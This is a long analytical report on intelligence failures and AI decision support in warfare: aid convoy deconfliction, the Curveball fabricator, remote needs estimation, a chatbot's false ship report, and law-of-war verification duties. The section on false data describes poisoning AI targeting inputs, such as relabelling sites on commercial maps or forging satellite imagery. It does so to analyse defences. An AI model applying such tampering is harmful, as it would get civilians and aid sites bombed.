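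World Central Kitchen's plan was also incomplete. The charity required its guards to be unarmed, but a locally hired guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and brigade officers concluded from drone video alone that Hamas was hijacking the aid.

Brigade staff asked the liaison office about the gunmen, but the office had no live link to the convoy. It eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a staff member at the warehouse, who replied that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange apparently continued after the missiles had hit. Binskin thought direct communication would probably have cleared up the confusion quickly.

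Other safeguards failed. Senior officers had refused permission to strike near the warehouse, and the division commander had forbidden further strikes around aid convoys that night. When the WCK cars drove away from the trucks, brigade staff decided they could attack. A drone operator thought he had seen someone put a gun into a car, but the army later said it was a bag. After hitting the first car, the staff hit the other two within four minutes without identifying them again, even though their rules required it.

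Just Security's article described the convoy as following its agreed route, but Binskin found that it had not, and that Israeli investigators discovered this only later. The cars' final turn came after the decision to strike. The Israeli military nevertheless mentioned a deviation in August 2026 when it announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. Britain, Australia and Canada called that decision "shameful" (The Irish Times, *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision*, 2026). The brigade's dismissed chief of staff, Nochi Mendel, still defends his order, saying the drone crew had confirmed an armed man (Abushamala, *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*, 2026).

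Clearer markings would help drone crews, but logos can be copied. In August 2025 Israel struck men it described as terrorists posing as World Central Kitchen staff, and the charity condemned anyone posing as its staff, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. A call to the charity could establish whether a vehicle was its own when a camera could not.

#### How well does notification work?

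The investigations into Kunduz and the WCK strikes attribute the misidentifications to people and do not describe AI as a cause. Software could have automatically shown the attackers the hospital's coordinates or the convoy's plan, which might have prevented the first strike in each case. But it would have had no information about the armed guard unless someone had reported him.

Faster delivery does not help if an attacker ignores or misuses the information. Just Security's article lists eight other incidents in Gaza in which Israeli forces harmed aid groups that had notified them. In Syria, journalists found that strikes hit 69 notified sites between 2015 and 2020, and many people believe that Russian and Syrian forces deliberately targeted some of them. Some medical groups there had refused to take part because they feared being targeted.

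Long lists are also hard to verify. The Yemen list grew to more than 28,000 places, including cement factories and restaurants that UN staff had visited. At one minute per place, one person would need 467 hours to check it. Chatham House recommends listing only sites that aid organisations control, because those organisations can't vouch for the rest.

Nobody can yet give a success rate for humanitarian notification systems. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, reviewed 13 systems and found little evidence-based research on them. When a pilot avoids a hospital because of a notification, news outlets seldom report it, as with cancelled strikes.

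### Estimating needs from a distance

Aid agencies must also decide how much food, water and shelter to send to places they can't enter. Satellite images show damaged roofs, flooded fields and new rows of tents. Phone records, where companies share them, show roughly how many users have moved and in which direction. Models can combine this data with earlier household surveys to estimate, for example, how many people are short of food. These methods can cover a whole region every week without putting an interviewer in danger.

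But visible damage does not reliably indicate human harm, as the survey in northern Iraq showed. Khan told Airwars that Shura had suffered "incredible devastation" but probably the fewest civilian deaths of the three areas, because most residents had left before the heaviest bombing. An analyst who used the number of destroyed buildings to rank the areas by civilian deaths could have put them in the wrong order. The images were still valuable for finding the sites, and interviewers could then ask who had been inside.

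Phone data have a different weakness, which is that they leave out people without phones. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 households live in a district and 700 of them have a phone. When fighting starts, half of the households with phones leave, but only a fifth of the others do, because they are poorer and can't afford transport. An analyst who relied on the phone data would estimate that 500 households remain, when the real number is 590. An agency that sent food for 500 would leave 90 households without any.

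A small survey of the remaining households could correct this. If interviewers found that 41% had no phone, analysts could divide the 350 phone-owning households still in the area by 0.59 to estimate that about 590 households remained in total. They could not get the 41% figure from the phone records.

Models have the same problem, because developers can check estimates only where they have survey results, usually in places interviewers could reach. A besieged town may differ from those places in ways the model's training data doesn't cover, such as a checkpoint that stops people using the nearest well. Agencies could measure the error by recording the model's estimate while a town is still closed to interviewers, then surveying households soon after interviewers can enter.

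*The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) estimates that 68% of crisis data were available and up to date across 22 aid operations, down from 74% a year earlier, after unprecedented funding cuts. If agencies use models to save money on fieldwork, they will also have fewer recent surveys to check the models against.

When nobody can enter an area, a remote estimate may be far better than none. After the Minab strike, for example, Airwars named most of the dead without visiting. But many open sources exist only because local people have posted names, photographs or memories of someone they knew.

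### Aid workers' own use of AI

Most aid workers who use AI use it for writing, research and translation. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Fewer than 10% used AI for satellite imagery, forecasting, machine learning or coding. The table compares the results with those of a survey in May and June 2025.

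| Share of respondents | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI for work | 93% | 95% |
| Used it daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Believed it had led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |
| Considered themselves expert users | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |

People chose whether to take part, so the survey probably overstates how many aid workers use AI. The rise in confidence is also not evidence of better decisions, because in experiments described earlier, flawed AI advice made people more confident and less accurate.

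The survey does not show whether organisations now interview fewer people, but AI could weaken local knowledge without reducing the number of interviews. Suppose a field worker interviews 40 villagers and a language model condenses the notes into "water is the main need". If the summary omits that three women avoid the well because of men at a nearby checkpoint, the agency might repair the well and not know why so few people use it.

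One safeguard is for a local colleague to compare the summary with the original notes, in the language of the interview. Airwars similarly has Arabic-speaking researchers interpret reports from Gaza. Another safeguard is to read the findings back to residents and ask what is missing before anyone spends money. An agency could test its process by checking a random sample of summaries and counting how many omit something that would have changed the plan.

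Local organisations use AI daily more than any other group in the survey, but only 13% of their respondents reported an AI policy, compared with 39% at UN agencies. About two-thirds of AI users relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. If there is no policy, a worker may paste a witness's testimony into such a tool without anyone checking whether it could identify the witness. Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, calls for better governance and more local leadership.

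The amount of checking may depend on funding. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes AI as "the technology of humanitarian austerity", a promise of efficiency for organisations that face more suffering with fewer resources. A tool that saves a field worker two hours could free time for another village visit, or a manager could use it to justify cutting the post.

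### Why aid workers cannot be intelligence sources

Armed forces can copy some of these methods, such as grading local reports and visiting sites after a strike, but they cannot treat aid agencies as a network of informants. Aid workers can reach people on both sides of a front line because each side believes they are not helping the other. If a militia suspects that a nurse is reporting on its fighters, it may close the clinic or kill her.

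Even notifying warring parties of humanitarian sites can reveal military information. Chatham House gives the example of a warehouse on an aid agency's notification list that an armed group seizes and fills with weapons. If the agency leaves the warehouse on the list, others may accuse the agency of shielding a military target. If the agency removes it, the other side can infer that something has changed and may bomb the warehouse. Some agencies have dealt with this by updating the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that no single removal stands out.

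An aid agency could properly notify all sides that three displaced families were sleeping in the back building of the compound from the first section, but it would give up its neutrality if it said whose trucks came on Tuesdays. A military that wants to know about the trucks has to find out another way, and should not send someone who could pass for an aid worker. Khan told Airwars that many Iraqis took Westerners for aid workers, so she had to make very clear that she was a journalist.

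The people who give information take the greatest risk. Razzo's niece secretly photographed the ruins of his house while Islamic State still ruled Mosul. In Minab, victims' families feared retribution for speaking out, and the authorities reportedly detained people who tried to contact foreign media, according to AP (2026). As with intelligence reports, withholding a name may not hide who spoke. Sometimes it is safest not to ask people for information, even if the account of the strike stays incomplete.

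## Are human sources more reliable, and can AI help to use them?

Residents could have corrected many of the errors described so far. But people also lie, guess and repeat rumours, and one of the most damaging intelligence mistakes of recent decades came from a single informant. Staff need to test a human report as carefully as a machine's output, and software can help them.

### Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi man arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants and that he had worked on them. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the BND shared his reports with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on them when he made the case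 against Iraq at the UN Security Council. The plants did not exist, and in 2011 the informant, Rafid Ahmed Alwan, told *The Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

A US presidential commission traced the error through the agencies in a 2005 report. The DIA's human intelligence service, which distributed Curveball's reports, thought vetting him was not its job. CIA analysts compared his claims with earlier intelligence and found them technically plausible. But a well-informed liar can also make plausible claims, which is why NATO's grading system rates the source separately from the information.

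The Germans would not let the CIA question Curveball or read the original transcripts. He had spoken in English and Arabic, the BND had recorded his answers in German, and the DIA had translated them into English. Only one American met him before the war, a Pentagon employee on loan to the CIA who visited in May 2000 to check his story that an accident with a biological agent had killed several coworkers. The medical evidence was inconclusive, but the visitor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

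Satellite images also contradicted Curveball. He said the mobile plants at one site travelled along a path that turned out to have a wall across it, as two foreign services pointed out in 2001. American analysts set the images aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. They also took the failure of UN inspectors to find any mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Satellite images could have corrected a human source here, much as people on the ground could have corrected the database in Minab, but the analysts' assumption that Iraq was hiding the plants let them explain away any image that contradicted him.

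Some of the evidence in Curveball's favour was a weak test of whether he was genuine. Other intelligence confirmed that buildings stood where he said they did, but a CIA group chief objected that this showed only that he had been there, and that he might have taken other details from public material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a genuine insider would describe a site's layout correctly 95% of the time, and a fabricator who had visited it 90% of the time. A correct description then raises the chance that he is genuine from 50% to only 51%. If 5% of genuine insiders and 30% of fabricators would mistakenly describe vehicles using a route that was blocked by a wall, that mistake then lowers the chance from 51% to 15%.

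Readers outside the agencies could not see how much depended on Curveball. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, attributed its judgement on mobile plants to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and two other sources had supplied one each. The estimate also included reporting from a further source whom the agencies had already judged to be a fabricator. The error also spread to other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* quotes an analyst who said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological ones.

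There had been warnings about Curveball for years. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. That December, the group chief argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on him, noting that he had been more helpful when he needed help to settle in Germany. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that his information was detailed and technically accurate. The commission found that the official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst and played down the doubts in his summary.

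Whether the warnings reached the CIA's leaders is still disputed. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, says he warned its director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy before Powell's speech. Both men deny it. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence, but the German official Drumheller cited has also denied calling Curveball a fabricator.

In 2003 a CIA analyst working in Iraq reported serious doubts about the story. The Carnegie Endowment noted the commission's finding that, late that year, the CIA was reluctant to admit the fabrication because of how the admission would look to its leaders and to policymakers. The agency did not formally withdraw the source's reports until 2004.

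In this case the CIA officers who specialised in running agents were more sceptical than the analysts who read the reports. Better handling of human sources, starting with a meeting between an experienced officer and the informant, might therefore have prevented the mistake.

### Paid tips, feuds and double agents

Like Curveball, many informants stand to gain from telling interrogators what interests them. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, US forces dropped leaflets offering large sums for members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that his country had handed 369 people to the United States and earned millions of dollars in bounties. Those payments do not show how many of the captives were innocent, but someone could be paid for handing over a stranger as a terrorist long before anyone established who the stranger was.

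Other informants wanted to harm a rival. In August 2008, US and Afghan forces raided the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan, and American aircraft killed 33 civilians by the US military's count and about 90 by the UN's. Afghan officials said a man with a grudge against a local family had supplied false information. The US military maintained that Taliban fighters had been in the village.

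An informant who is feuding with a family can use local knowledge to make a false report convincing. The informant knows the family's names, which house is theirs and when they expect guests, and those details will check out. A handler can ask someone from a different family about the same house and find out whether the informant has a dispute with the owner over land or money. A grudge does not prove the report false, because a rival may be the only person willing to tell the truth.

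A double agent deceives on behalf of the other side. In December 2009 Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, came to a CIA base near Khost in eastern Afghanistan. Jordan's intelligence service had recruited him, and the CIA hoped he would lead it to al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri. He blew himself up before anyone searched him, killing seven CIA employees and two other people. The agency later found that a Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer about him weeks earlier, and that the CIA officer had not passed the warning on. The prospect of reaching al-Zawahiri had made people less careful.

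Adding more agents does not always solve the problem. In 1987 a Cuban intelligence officer, Florentino Aspillaga, defected and revealed that nearly all of the Cubans the CIA believed it had recruited were working for the Cuban government. Their reports could support one another because a single service was writing them. The three data feeds that repeated one old label agreed for a similar reason. With both human sources and data feeds, analysts need to ask whether the reports could have a common origin.

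### Pressure on informants

Some people inform because they are afraid. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 signed a public letter refusing to take part in further operations against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information, such as people's sexual preferences and health problems, and that Israel used it to force Palestinians to collaborate. The army rejected the criticism and said it held its personnel to high ethical standards.

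Coercing informants is wrong, and it also gives them a reason to invent information. An informant who must give his handler a name each month to keep a secret safe will give one even if he knows nothing. Automated analysis could make this worse, because software that searches messages and medical or bank records for signs of a militant can also search them for an affair or a debt that a handler could use as a threat.

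Informants can also be killed because of what they know, and people can be killed merely on suspicion of informing. Amnesty International found that Hamas forces killed at least 23 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza, many of them accused of collaborating with Israel. At least 16 had been in Hamas's custody since before the fighting began, so they could hardly have helped Israel during it. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Investigators disagreed over whether a traitor had exposed them or Chinese hackers had broken into the system they used to contact their handlers.

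These dangers can also make sources less reliable. A frightened source may cancel meetings, leave out details that could identify him, or say whatever ends the conversation soonest. A service that protects its sources is therefore more likely to get accurate reports.

### How software could help

Most writing about AI in intelligence has concerned analysts, but Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, that AI is already changing the work of case officers, who recruit and handle agents. Mulligan is a former case officer who now works at RAND. Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in her first public speech, in December 2025, that her officers would have to be as comfortable with computer code as with human sources.

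The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One (2026). In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans for "AI coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgements and compare the drafts with the agency's professional standards. He said the AI would not do the analysts' thinking, but he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

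The Curveball case suggests several useful jobs for such software, and some limits.

Translation is the most obvious way AI could help services use human sources. Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, expects that as the technology matures, services will have less need to recruit and train linguists in difficult languages. Machine translation could also protect a source, since every interpreter is one more person who might reveal the source's name. But Roni Numa's finding about Israeli units that trusted speech-to-text software is a reason for caution. An interpreter who grew up nearby may notice that an informant's accent doesn't match his story. Translation software also can't help when a service lacks the original material, as when the Germans refused to give the CIA their transcripts.

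Searching old reports is a more promising use of AI. A language model could go through 100 reports from one person, collect every statement about a given building, and list the contradictions and the dates when the story changed. The CIA's group chief had noticed that Curveball's reporting improved over time, then declined after he received permission to stay in Germany. Software could show such a pattern to everyone who used the reports. It could also check whether details were already public when he supplied them, as she suspected.

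A simpler program could count how many of the reports behind a judgement come from each source. If it had printed "about 100 of 102 reports come from one man" beside the judgement on mobile plants, Powell's staff would have known what to ask. It could also compare every source cited in a draft with the list of known fabricators. This check matters more as analysts use language models to search archives. A model may retrieve a false report years after the service has withdrawn it, unless someone has also marked the original and every document that quotes it.

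Checking a claim against other data would have been less decisive. Software could have found the wall in the satellite images, but people had already found it. Software would have helped only if the contradiction between the wall and the claim had stayed visible in later assessments until someone resolved it with evidence.

Software could also suggest whom to ask. For the compound in the first section, it might detect a conflict between the old map and the neighbour's account, and suggest the flour merchant or a former customs officer as people who would know. It should leave out aid workers, for the reasons given in the previous section. A list of possible sources is dangerous, since an adversary who steals it learns whom to watch, and an unscrupulous handler could use it to choose people to threaten.

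AI models that run on a phone or laptop may reduce one of these risks. *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) reports that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, expects more efficient models could give an officer in the field a powerful assistant even in remote or closed areas. The officer could then check a source's story during the meeting without sending the source's words over a network, although police who seized the device might still find those words on it.

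None of this directly shows whether someone is lying. A service could measure how much the software helps by having officers assess the files of past sources, both genuine sources and fabricators, with and without it. The test should use cases that were never made public, because a language model's training data will include accounts of known fabricators such as Curveball. The software would be worth having if it helped officers catch more fabricators without rejecting more genuine sources.

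### Operations that used both

Successful operations show that a service can run agents and use advanced analysis at the same time, but public accounts rarely make clear how much each contributed.

In September 2024, Hezbollah members' pagers and walkie-talkies exploded across Lebanon. About a week later, Israel killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Jones and Geist Pinfold recount that two former Mossad officers told the US programme *60 Minutes* the pager plot had taken a decade. Software alone could not have carried it out, because Hezbollah had to buy the devices, so people had to pose as ordinary suppliers. That took skill at deceiving others in person, which is different from having a source who reports from inside the group.

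A *Financial Times* article cited by Jones and Geist Pinfold described how Hezbollah's involvement in the Syrian civil war had exposed it. The group recruited quickly and became easier for spies to infiltrate. It also put up posters of its dead fighters, which gave Israel's algorithms names and connections to analyse. The published accounts do not establish what an agent contributed to finding Nasrallah.

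The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 is weaker evidence. Khan and Kumar report that Israeli and US intelligence located him by combining hacked surveillance cameras, communications data and long-term analysis of behaviour. They describe Israel recruiting Iranian dissidents and communicating with spies through Persian-language radio channels as part of its wider campaign in Iran, but they do not say that any agent played a role in this strike.

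The raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019 is a clearer example, because the Americans used both an informant and Maven. These operations were all aimed at a few very important people or a single organisation, and services could spend years on them. A headquarters with 1,000 targets to process in a day can't recruit an informant for each one. Israel's own effort was uneven, as it had few agents in Gaza during the same years it was preparing the pager plot.

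### False data and human confirmation

Adversaries can also falsify technical sources. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or analyses. Altered training data can cause mistakes long afterwards, while a forged image or document misleads the system about one case. For example, an enemy could pay someone to relabel the compound as a clinic on a commercial map to protect the militia supplies there, or to relabel a rival's clinic as a militia site to get it bombed.

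Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that decision-support systems become more exposed to tampering as they become more useful. They work better with more data, so armed forces add commercial and public information to their own, which outsiders can tamper with more easily than military data. Corrupted public data can also harm civilians and businesses that use it, even if the attacker meant only to fool a targeting system.

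AI has made forgery easier. Until recently, teams of people had to write posts and manage false accounts. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) describes AI agents that can each run thousands of accounts with consistent personal histories, and generators that can produce satellite images of troops who were never there. Disinformation can reach a large audience. *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* cites an estimate that about three million people viewed one campaign attributed to Russia during the dispute over Greenland.

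Krohley concludes that first-hand human observation will become much more valuable, because someone standing at the border can see whether the tanks in an image exist. But Krohley also thinks that people would be overwhelmed if they had to filter the false material alone, and that the US military therefore needs its own AI agents to find fakes and networks of automated accounts. The two proposals are compatible if machines discard the fakes they can detect and people check the few remaining claims that matter most. But a machine has to choose those claims, and a good forgery may never reach a person because nothing about it looked suspicious. Staff could guard against this by also sending people to check some randomly chosen claims.

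Krohley also proposes that troops write structured analyses of local society for the military's AI systems, instead of isolated observations. He runs an advisory firm in this field and has a stake in the idea, but it addresses the problem that software misses reports in awkward formats. But too rigid a format could lose the reasons behind a judgement, as the hamlet ratings did in Vietnam.

Human confirmation is useful only if it is independent. A resident who reports tanks at the border may have seen them, or may have seen the same forged picture that analysts have. A handler has to ask where she was standing, what time it was and who else was there. Otherwise, analysts may mistake a report based on the forgery for independent confirmation of it.

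### The Chinese ship

A chatbot can also produce false intelligence without any help from an enemy. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. A source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

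The mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was carrying.

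Several outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so their agreement does not further confirm it. Their accounts also differ on some details. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas Ynet attributes it to the chatbot. Homeland Security Newswire uses the case in its article on data corruption, but the detailed accounts of CNN's story describe a chatbot's error and mention no tampering by an adversary.

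Much of the damage came from the document's official format, which officers are used to trusting. The document evidently did not make clear that a chatbot had supplied its main finding. Powell's audience had similarly heard about several sources, although nearly all the information came from one man. In both cases, decision-makers needed to know where the claim came from more than they needed further detail about the weapons.

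Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying these systems' output, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some said AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. None of the experiments described earlier tested this by comparing analysts of different ages.

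People caught the error by reading the report closely, and there is no sign that they had to ask an agent. They could have caught it much sooner. A specialist in nuclear equipment could have read the manifest, and the staff in Hawaii could have explained what their information did and didn't show. If doubts remained, someone who had worked at the port where the ship was loaded might have known what was in the containers.

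## What human judgement do law and policy require?

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship by reading it closely. The law of war requires people to verify a target before an attack, but it doesn't list the sources they must consult. Whether they have to look beyond an AI system therefore depends on what else they could find out and what that would take.

### The rules on attacks

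International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to everyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack. The rule of distinction allows them to aim attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of constant care requires armed forces to try to spare civilians throughout their operations, including during planning.

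Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one. Article 52 requires them to presume that a school or a house is not in military use if there is doubt.

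In the compound example, militia supplies would make the shed a military objective, but the families in the back building would still be civilians. Staff would first have to verify that the trucks carry supplies for the militia. The commander would then have to weigh the likely harm to the families against the value of destroying the supplies. The neighbour's account is relevant to both judgements.

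More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain and most other NATO members. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as law, binds them instead. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify probably customary in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as updated in 2023, commanders must also take feasible precautions. The UN mission on Iran could therefore apply the "feasible" standard to the Minab strike although neither country had ratified the Protocol.

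### What counts as feasible

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf reads this to mean that staff must carry out a check if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to troops or missed targets. Most rules of war do not allow this weighing. A state can't argue, for example, that the ban on attacking civilians is too burdensome to obey.

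Wolf compares a system that gets 20% of its proposed targets wrong with one that gets 1% wrong. Suppose an extra check would halve the errors. For every 1,000 proposed targets, it would remove 100 mistakes with the first system but only five with the second. A commander might have to accept a day's delay to run the check on the first system's targets, but not on the second's.

To make that comparison, the commander needs to know how often the system is wrong, and Wolf treats measuring the error rate as itself a precaution. A figure such as the 90% accuracy reported for Lavender is only as reliable as the records staff used to check the system's output.

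A lack of human sources may not excuse a failure to check a target. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a UN war crimes tribunal. The committee said a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and have forces use the available technical means to identify targets. This was advice to a prosecutor, not a court ruling, but it suggests that part of the duty arises before any particular target appears. An army that can't question anyone because it dismissed its interpreters helped create that problem. The committee's statement does not settle how far a commander is responsible for cuts a minister made years earlier.

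### Where errors enter

Wolf divides targeting with an AI decision-support system into stages and illustrates them with press reports about Lavender, without vouching for the reports. People first decide which groups or objects they may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group. They then choose a method for recognising members and the features to look for. Next, the software proposes individuals and an operator accepts or rejects each one. Finally, someone has to find the person selected. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because careful legal work on one factory is useless if a pilot then bombs a different one.

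How well software can identify lawful targets depends heavily on the features it uses. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can itself make someone a lawful target, whereas a uniform is only evidence, though usually good evidence, that the wearer belongs to an army. Changing phones often is much weaker evidence that someone is a fighter, so software combines it with many other signs. That combination may be unreliable in a new place. For example, if most of the fighters in the training data came from one ethnic group, the software may wrongly mark civilians from that group as fighters elsewhere.

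Someone must also decide how closely a person has to match to be marked as a fighter. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of those who match fully are fighters, but only half of all fighters match fully. If there were 1,000 fighters, this strict setting would find 500 of them and wrongly mark about five civilians. If a looser setting found 800 fighters and 90% of the people it marked were fighters (both figures are invented), it would also mark about 89 civilians. The commander would find 300 more fighters but put about 84 more civilians on the list.

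An operator can catch such mistakes by looking at some of the data and asking whether the result seems right, although Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace all of the software's steps in the time available. An operator can also check a feature that the software has not used. The reported check that a Lavender target was male did this, though it would catch few errors. Wolf does not discuss residents, but what a neighbour knows about a man's job or who uses his phone would also be new information, and far more useful.

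Finding the person requires a separate check. According to the *+972 Magazine* report, a second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a man marked as a target reached his home. Wolf notes that the report does not explain how the program worked. If such a program follows a phone, it may send an alert when someone else, such as the man's brother, brings the phone home.

### When must staff ask a person?

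Article 57 doesn't mention human sources. But if "feasible" means what Wolf thinks it does, staff should ask a human source when the answer could reveal an error the system can't detect and they can get it in time without excessive cost or danger. Danger to the source should count too, since sources are usually civilians.

The duty is clearest when the information is already in the files or on a public website, as it was at Minab, because reading it takes minutes. Finding someone who knew Zabet Amanullah in Takhar would probably also have been feasible.

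The Kabul strike is harder to judge because the drone crews did not know whom to call. The law might more plausibly have required them to keep watching than to call someone. During the raid at Barisha, asking anyone was probably not feasible.

If staff cannot reach anyone to check, they still have to decide on the evidence they have. The doubt that the check would have addressed remains, and under Article 52 doubt about a house or a school counts against attacking it.

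### Can an estimate displace judgement?

Proportionality is harder to support with software than identification, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. Some specialists in the law of targeting argue that computed estimates can displace this judgement. Expected deaths are easier to express as a number than the harm to a town of losing its only bakery.

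A number can also influence people after they learn that it is wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose software estimates that two people sleep in the compound's back building, and the neighbour then reports three families, about 15 people. A commander who saw the software's estimate first might raise it only to six.

Critics see a similar danger in the casualty thresholds that the US military used to set. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than the threshold, the commander needed a superior's approval. The threshold determined who made the decision. It did not make any number of deaths lawful, but officers could come to regard deaths below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these thresholds from its doctrine by 2018.

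The same critics argue that proportionality should be the last safeguard, applied only after commanders have taken every feasible precaution. If software produces a casualty estimate within seconds, staff may go straight to weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage and neglect easier ways to avoid the harm, such as waiting until the families have left.

The anchoring argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about commanders. In the experiment with Israeli military personnel, participants were more averse to the algorithm when a strike would cause high collateral damage, which does not suggest that they simply accepted its recommendations. A numerical estimate can also restrain a commander who might otherwise assume that a building is empty.

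The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, accepts that software can help. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC noted that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. It also suggested tools that track civilians and warn troops about them, or that recognise emblems such as the red cross. Wolf similarly sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI must make more mistakes than one that doesn't.

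Better software may make the legal duty more demanding. Comparing 1,000 targets with public maps by hand could take a small team weeks, and a commander might reasonably call that infeasible before an urgent operation. If a program can do it in an hour, the commander can no longer make that argument. The time saved could also make it feasible to question someone about the few sites where the map and the target record disagree.

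### What the ICRC asks of users and designers

The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for the decision. Its submission includes 16 preliminary recommendations on AI decision-support systems. These recommendations do not bind states, although the ICRC bases many on existing law.

Under one ICRC recommendation, users must assess information "from all sources reasonably available" and must not rely on an AI system's output alone. The ICRC reasons that other sources may show that the output is incomplete, inaccurate or missing some local context.

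This does not require staff to ask a resident. A new satellite image might be enough to show whether a bridge is still standing, but it may not show who sleeps in a building. A second program that draws on the same database would add little in either case.

The ICRC comes closest to requiring human contact in its advice on detention. AI may help officials decide whom to hold and how to run a camp, but the officials should stay in direct contact with detainees. The ICRC warns that otherwise they will lose insights they need for good decisions. The same reasoning could apply to an intelligence service that stops meeting its sources, although the ICRC does not make that argument.

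The ICRC asks users to decide first whether a task suits an AI system, and it rules out such systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also asks users to train to recognise automation bias, and to slow down on purpose at times, a practice soldiers call tactical patience. After using a system, they are asked to review how it affected civilians and to suspend the system if they find a serious problem.

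Designers should build screens that let users challenge a result and see how old the underlying data are. They should also include data on where civilians live and how they move, and test the software against realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception. They should test it again whenever its function or intended use changes.

### What current policies say about sources

Governments have also adopted policies on military AI. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/58, which arranged talks on the subject, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process produced the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which is on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's website.

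The main American texts are the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Britain's defence directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from 2024, and NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021.

| Policy | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? | What it requires about sources |
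|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 80/58 | Nobody | Yes, as part of military AI | Nothing; it arranges talks |
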